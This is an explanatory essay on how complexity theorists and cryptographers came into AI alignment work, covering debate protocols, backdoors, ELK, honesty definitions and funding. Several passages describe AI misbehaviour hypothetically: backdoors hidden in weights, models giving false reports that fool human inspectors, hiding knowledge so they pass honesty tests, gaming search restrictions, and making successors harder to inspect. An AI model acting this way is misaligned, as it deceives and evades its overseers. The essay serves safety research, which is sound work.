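One test would have a skilled opponent plant flaws in some trained networks and inspectors try to find them. The opponent would be free to choose the data, the random numbers and the architecture, and would already have tested the flaws against the inspectors' published methods. The inspectors should not know which networks are flawed, and false alarms should count against them. If they kept finding the flaws, that would favour the view that trained networks are easier to inspect than the worst case. The evidence would be stronger if the same methods also worked on larger networks and on kinds of flaw not used to develop them.

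A backdoor would be evidence that these results do apply to trained networks if it survived ordinary training of every layer and well-funded inspectors could not find it in the weights, even after the planter told them that some of the models contained one. So would a proof that backdoors are undetectable under such training, or a capable model that made its successor harder to inspect without being asked to. An efficient attack on general lattices would break the assumption behind the proof for random Fourier features, but it would not show whether anyone could find a flaw in an ordinary trained network.

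## Why theoretical computer scientists have entered this work easily

Many of the theorems about debate, backdoors and heuristic estimators come from people who trained in complexity theory, cryptography or pure mathematics. Some published a useful result within months of starting work on AI safety. Others had already worked on related problems for decades and only seem new to the field.

### Who came, and what they did first

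| Researcher | Earlier work | Early work on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Algorithms, quantum money | Training from human preferences (2017), debate (2018) |
| Shafi Goldwasser | Definitions of secrecy, interactive proofs | Undetectable backdoors (2022) |
| Scott Aaronson | Quantum complexity theory | A watermark for machine-written text (2022) |
| Jonah Brown-Cohen | Complexity theory | Doubly-efficient debate (2023) |
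| Guy Rothblum | Doubly efficient proofs | Self-proving models (2024) |
| Yael Kalai | Doubly efficient proofs | Single-prover proofs with an oracle (2026) |
| Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun | Complexity theory | A correction to prover-estimator debate, then a new protocol (2026) |
| Andrea Lincoln | Fine-grained complexity | Adviser to UK AISI's Alignment Project |

Christiano wrote about alignment while he was a doctoral student. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving recalls that Christiano was already designing schemes for breaking hard questions into parts when Irving joined OpenAI in 2017. Irving has done much to recruit complexity theorists, though his own doctorate was in computational physics.

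Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum mostly continued their existing research, adding a circuit that queries people. They published their doubly efficient proofs together in 2008, and Kalai's 2026 protocols for robust computations rely on proofs of proximity, which Rothblum had helped to develop by 2013.

Aaronson is a better test. He has said he stayed out of alignment for years because it offered no experiments or well-posed mathematics that could prove him wrong. In June 2022 he announced a year's leave at OpenAI, and by November he was lecturing on a way to watermark text. A language model gives each possible next word a probability p. Aaronson's method uses a secret key and the preceding words to give each candidate a random-looking number r between 0 and 1, then picks the candidate with the largest r^(1/p). To anyone without the key, this looks like an ordinary random choice. If two candidates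 are equally likely, the method picks the one with the larger r, which averages 2/3 instead of 1/2, so anyone with the key can detect the watermark after a few hundred such choices. Aaronson worked this out quickly using a standard cryptographic tool, but a watermark helps to trace text and has no bearing on whether a model is aligned.

Chen, Li and Xun are the clearest example of theorists entering the field easily. Prover-estimator debate appeared in June 2025, and by October 2026 they had corrected its main theorem and published a new protocol with Brown-Cohen.

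The table leaves out people who tried and produced nothing, since they rarely publish. The record supports the claim that a theorist can prove a first theorem quickly, but it provides much less evidence about how soon anyone will solve the problem that motivated the theorem.

### Defining success before looking for a method

Cryptographers now learn early to state exactly what an attacker may do and what counts as a win before proposing a scheme, a habit that came with Goldwasser and Micali's definition of secrecy. Digital signatures show why this helps. In the simplest RSA scheme, the public key is a pair of numbers such as n = 33 and e = 3, and s is a valid signature on the message m if s³ leaves remainder m when divided by 33. Anyone can pick s = 5 and compute 5³ = 125, which leaves remainder 26, so 5 is a valid signature on 26 made without the secret key.

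In the 1980s Goldwasser, Micali and Ronald Rivest decided that a valid signature counts as a forgery even if the attacker had no control over the message, which in that case will usually be nonsense. Under their definition, the attacker may ask for signatures on any messages it likes, and wins by producing a valid signature on any other message. They chose this strict version because a designer can't know which messages will matter to later users, and a random-looking number might be somebody's encryption key.

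Theorists who had learned to define what each party may do before constructing anything could apply this habit to neural networks without knowing much about them. The 2022 backdoor paper, for example, first defines what the dishonest trainer and the tester may each do, then builds a backdoor.

ARC's early method is close to this. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu alternate between the roles of builder and breaker. The builder proposes a way to train a model to report what it knows, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. The breaker describes a model that would do well in that training and still give false reports. The builder's simplest idea is to train on questions people can answer. The breaker replies that the model might learn to predict what a person watching the cameras would say. Its answers in training would match an honest model's,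 but they would be wrong once someone had tampered with the cameras well enough to fool that person.

As in cryptography, one failure, however unlikely it seems, is enough to reject a proposal. But people have to judge whether the breaker's story could really happen, while anyone can check a forged signature. ARC also lacked a formal definition of what a model "knows", so the builder could not have proved that a proposal worked. In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and rewarded 32, but none solved the problem. The contest was easy to enter because the problem took only a few pages to explain and required no experiments.

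### Drafting a definition of honesty

One open problem AISI poses to theorists is to define honesty. The theorems on prover-estimator debate guarantee correct answers only to questions that debate can settle. On other questions, the debaters could say anything. AISI would like a weaker guarantee, that the model gives its real best guess, and suggests in one line that no small circuit should be much better than chance at distinguishing the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

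A referee draws a yes-or-no question from a fixed distribution and gets the model's answer. A tester sees the question and the answer and says whether the answer is correct. The tester can be any circuit with at most s gates, and it may call on the model's own learned heuristics. The model is honest if no such tester's probability of being right exceeds that of the best fixed guess by more than ε.

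Suppose the model is right on 90 per cent of questions. A tester that always says "correct" also scores 90 per cent. If a small circuit could use the model's heuristics to spot half of the wrong answers without flagging any right ones, it would score 95 per cent. That would show that the model could have done better using its own heuristics, and because the gain of 5 percentage points exceeds an ε of 1 per cent, the model would fail.

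Each part of the draft involves a choice:

- The questions come from a distribution. With ε at 1 per cent, a model could knowingly lie on one question in 1,000 and pass. But the definition would be empty for a single question, since one of the two fixed guesses is always right.
- The limit s decides what counts as knowing. If s is huge, the model is dishonest whenever it misses something it could have worked out with great effort. If s is tiny, it can lie about anything that takes a little thought.
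- The baseline is the best fixed guess, as in the definition of secrecy, so ordinary mistakes are not lies.
- The referee knows the right answer. A theorem can assume this, but a company can run the test only on questions whose answers it already has.

A breaker would attack the phrase "the model's own learned heuristics". A model with some of its knowledge in an obfuscated component that no small tester could use would pass the test while lying. We could require the tester to have access to everything the model can compute, but then we would have to explain how a tester of limited size gets that access.

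### Proving the wrong thing

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes have criticised this way of working since *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004). In *Another Look at Security Definitions* (2013), they argue that elegant definitions often leave out real attacks. In one example, Bob's key is again n = 33 and e = 3, and he has signed the message 26 with the signature 5. Chris then publishes his own key, n = 3,099 and e = 5. 5⁵ is 3,125, which leaves remainder 26 when divided by 3,099, so Bob's signature is also valid under Chris's key. If 26 was a winning competition entry with no name on it, Chris can claim the prize. The standard definition doesn't count this as a forgery, because Chris signed nothing in Bob's name. The same kind of attack works against schemes that meet that definition.

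Oded Goldreich answered the 2004 essay in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), defending rigorous definitions and proofs and accusing Koblitz and Menezes of misunderstanding theoretical research. Perhaps a better reply is that cryptographers can repair a definition once they see what it missed. Chris's trick fails if every signer includes the public key in the message. In 2009, Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson found an attack on a version of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, that other researchers had proved secure. The proof assumed that a server decrypts each message whole, but real servers decrypt it in pieces. Paterson and Watson then widened the model and proved another version secure within it.

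This reply carries over to alignment only in part. The repairs worked because someone found each attack, everyone could see that it succeeded, and the damage was limited. Alignment theorists have already caught some mismatches on paper. For example, the 2022 backdoor in random Fourier features is undetectable, but it gives its owner no advantage over outsiders. If a mismatch appears only when a very capable system is in use, there might be no chance to revise the definition. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Edmund Lau's write-up of a talk by Irving, recommends that researchers state what each formalisation captures and misses. This takes little effort and would at least show readers where to look for mismatches.

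### Problems posed to theorists

The definition of honesty is one of many problems on AISI's list. The following six come from AISI, ARC and the 2026 papers, and a newcomer can tell what would count as progress on each.

1. *The cost of the estimator.* In prover-estimator debate, the proof that Bob has a good strategy relies on an exponential-time algorithm. AISI thinks this is probably unavoidable, and asks for a proof, a counterexample, or natural assumptions under which polynomial time is enough. Li and colleagues have sidestepped the question. Their Bob solves a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, to decide how often to pick each subclaim, and needs no estimates.

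2. *A threshold theorem for arguments.* In the 1950s John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable circuit from unreliable gates, provided that each gate fails rarely and independently. AISI asks for a similar way to turn a fragile argument into a stable one. Human errors are not independent, and some steps have no backup. If a debater begins by restating the question and gets it wrong, all the later evidence is about the wrong question. Chen and colleagues propose redundancy but have no theorem.

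3. *Structure in human judgement.* The problem is to get past Li and colleagues' lower bound by finding a property that people's answers plausibly have and that lets a protocol ask fewer questions. Chen and colleagues describe their protocol for low-degree polynomials as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, a more plausible description of a person.

4. *Search that a model cannot exploit.* When a task has many good solutions, we want one of them without letting the model choose which. AISI considers requiring the solution's text to have a particular hash value. With a 20-bit value, about one text in a million qualifies. But a model could keep the plan it wants and reword it about a million times until the hash matches. The restriction has to apply to the plan and not the wording, and AISI leaves open how to do this.

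5. *Defence without learning.* The problem is to find a natural class of functions with an efficient defence against backdoors but no efficient PAC learner, since Christiano and colleagues' examples need a random oracle. Decision trees on uniformly random inputs are a candidate, because the best known learning algorithm for them takes about n^(log n) steps. Nobody has shown that a faster one is impossible.

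6. *Rare failures.* Given a network's weights and a distribution of inputs, estimate the probability of an output that is too rare for sampling to find. AISI would welcome even a "galactic" algorithm, one that is efficient only at sizes nobody will ever use. ARC's cumulant method works on wide random networks, and trained networks remain open. AISI lists the computational no-coincidence conjecture beside this problem.

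### The Alignment Project

These lists are part of a recruitment plan. UK AISI's alignment team sketches safety cases, looks for gaps in them, restates those gaps as problems in an existing field such as theoretical computer science, and funds people in that field who don't yet work on alignment.

The money comes from the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which would average about £450,000 each if they received the whole fund. In the same announcement, UK AISI promised another round in the summer of 2026, but its page *The Alignment Project* now states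 that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely this year.

The fund supported theorists from several fields, not complexity theorists in particular. UK AISI's three showcase projects are Yoshua Bengio's work on a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, a study of incentives by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, and research on more predictable training by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* also lists Ben Van Roy, Ramesh Johari and John Duchi, who work on learning, statistics and operations research. The largest grant for complexity theory came from Good Ventures, which lists $1.65 million over three years for Aaronson's research on AI safety at the University of Texas at Austin.

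In August 2025, Irving posted *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (2025) on a forum for Lean users, inviting theorists to a conference in London that October. He wanted more experts in complexity theory and other areas, including people new to safety. When a reader asked, "Why complexity theory?", Irving linked to the problem list. Irving listed the dates as 29 to 31 October, but the keynote was on the 28th according to Lau's write-up.

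Irving and others from the alignment team have since left to found Resolution, a research organisation, with staff from Timaeus, a group that applies algebraic geometry to learning. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and complexity theory is one of its six starting areas. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is outright and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The full grant is several times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

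### Why entry was easy

The problems in this work closely resemble older ones. Complexity theorists had already used fractional block sensitivity to measure how many queries it takes to check an untrusted proof. Li and colleagues matched this measure to the stability of an argument, and could then use existing mathematics for most of what they needed.

Proofs are also easier to judge than most alignment research. An outsider can publish a theorem without access to a frontier model, and a stranger can find the mistake in it, as Chen, Li and Xun did. Colleagues will also respect a theorist's proof that a form of oversight cannot work. Irving points out that some of the most famous results in complexity theory are obstacles, such as Baker, Gill and Solovay's on P versus NP.

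Little machine learning is needed, at least for debate and single-prover proofs, where the model is just a Turing machine or a circuit.

All this was equally true in 2018, when Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved their theorem about PSPACE, yet few complexity theorists followed for about four years. So these advantages explain why entry was easy, but not its timing. Part of the reason must be that AI became much more capable. Irving thinks recruitment has become easier because everyone is more worried. The problem lists and the money probably helped produce the 2026 papers, but they can't explain Goldwasser's work on backdoors, which came three years before the fund.

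### Is easy entry a sign of relevance?

Theoretical computer scientists may have entered this field easily partly because its founders described it in terms that suited them. Early work on debate assumed that an AI system could solve PSPACE-complete problems, which let theorists use what they knew about PSPACE. Lechner and colleagues doubt this assumption because they hold that an ordinary or quantum Turing machine can efficiently simulate any computer we can build. If they are right that learning matters more, part of the fit with complexity theory came from how early work modeled AI rather than from AI itself.

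In his talk, Irving borrows from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five possible worlds that differ in which problems are hard. In Irving's "Adversaria", a capable system will find and exploit any gap between what we asked for and what we meant, so oversight has to withstand the worst case. In "Basinland", training tends to pull a nearly aligned model the rest of the way, and the task is to start close enough. Cryptographic definitions suit Adversaria, but in Basinland they might demand far more than is necessary and reject methods that would have worked. Irving says we don't know which world we are in. Lincoln, in a statement for UK AISI, supports provable guarantees where a solution "must be robust to optimization pressure", which is a good reason if such pressure is the main danger.

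The best evidence that the theory is relevant is the problem of obfuscated arguments, which appeared in Barnes's experiments with people before it appeared in the theory. We would not expect a theory invented only to suit theorists to run into the same obstacle. But nobody can yet test most of the theorems on real systems. According to Irving, current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, whereas the theorems concern debates with many rounds. Irving also says that no current method of scalable oversight definitely works at scale, even in a toy mathematical model.

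Easy entry is therefore weak evidence of relevance. It mostly shows that someone has stated the problem well enough for a mathematician to begin.

### When machines write the proofs

Newcomers brought the ability to prove theorems, and AI systems now have some of it. *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (2026) is an example on a topic close to debate. Every problem that a quantum computer can solve efficiently has a single-prover interactive proof, but the paper shows that this fails relative to some oracle. Debate covers such problems even relative to an oracle, because the theorem about PSPACE relativizes. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, supplied the idea behind the first version of the proof in an argument for a more complicated case. The human authors then found a better bound for the simpler case they had wanted, and checked and simplified the proof.

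Models can also act as referees. *Quantum Interactive Proofs of Proximity* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Sol found an error in the running time claimed for one theorem. The author developed a new algorithm in conversation with the model, then wrote the final proof without AI help.

Irving expects theory to be easier to automate than experiments, because machines can check proofs and models improve fastest on tasks with a reliable reward. He thinks that people, and perhaps later machines, will then spend their time on definitions while software proves conjectures and finds counterexamples. He also hopes that the mathematics alignment needs is shallow, since a new definition can transform a subject in months while a deep theory takes decades.

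If he is right, skill at choosing theorems will gain value as skill at proving them loses it. This makes Koblitz and Menezes's complaint more pressing, because a system that can prove a hundred theorems a day can prove them all about the wrong definition, and a Lean certificate for each would not reveal the mistake. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that nobody can measure alignment directly, so researchers study proxies and have to judge what the results imply. A model's errors in that kind of judgement are hard to notice. Automated proving does help researchers test a definition they doubt, because they can quickly ask the system for the definition's strangest consequences, as a breaker would.

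### What a newcomer needs to know

The research that requires the least knowledge of machine learning tends to be the furthest from trained networks, so a theorist who wants to affect practice will probably have to learn some machine learning anyway.

| Line of work | Theory to learn first | Machine learning needed |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with unlimited debaters | PSPACE, oracles, query complexity | None |
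| Debate with limited debaters | The same, plus game theory and block sensitivity | How training rewards a model |
| Single-prover and rewindable proofs | Sum-check, proofs of proximity, error-correcting codes, hashing | None for the theorems |
| Self-proving models | Interactive proofs, basic learning theory | Training small transformers |
| Planting backdoors | Signatures, lattice problems, high-dimensional probability | How networks start and how training changes them |
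| Obfuscation and filters | Indistinguishability obfuscation, pseudorandom functions, time-lock puzzles | Little |
| Defending against backdoors | PAC learning, VC dimension, self-correction | Little |
| Heuristic estimators | Probability, cumulants, random matrices | Network design; interpretability for trained networks |
| The no-coincidence conjecture | Circuits, NP and coNP, random permutations | None |
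| Learning during debate | Online learning, equilibria | Reinforcement learning |
| Experiments with judges | Statistics, experimental design | Running and training language models |
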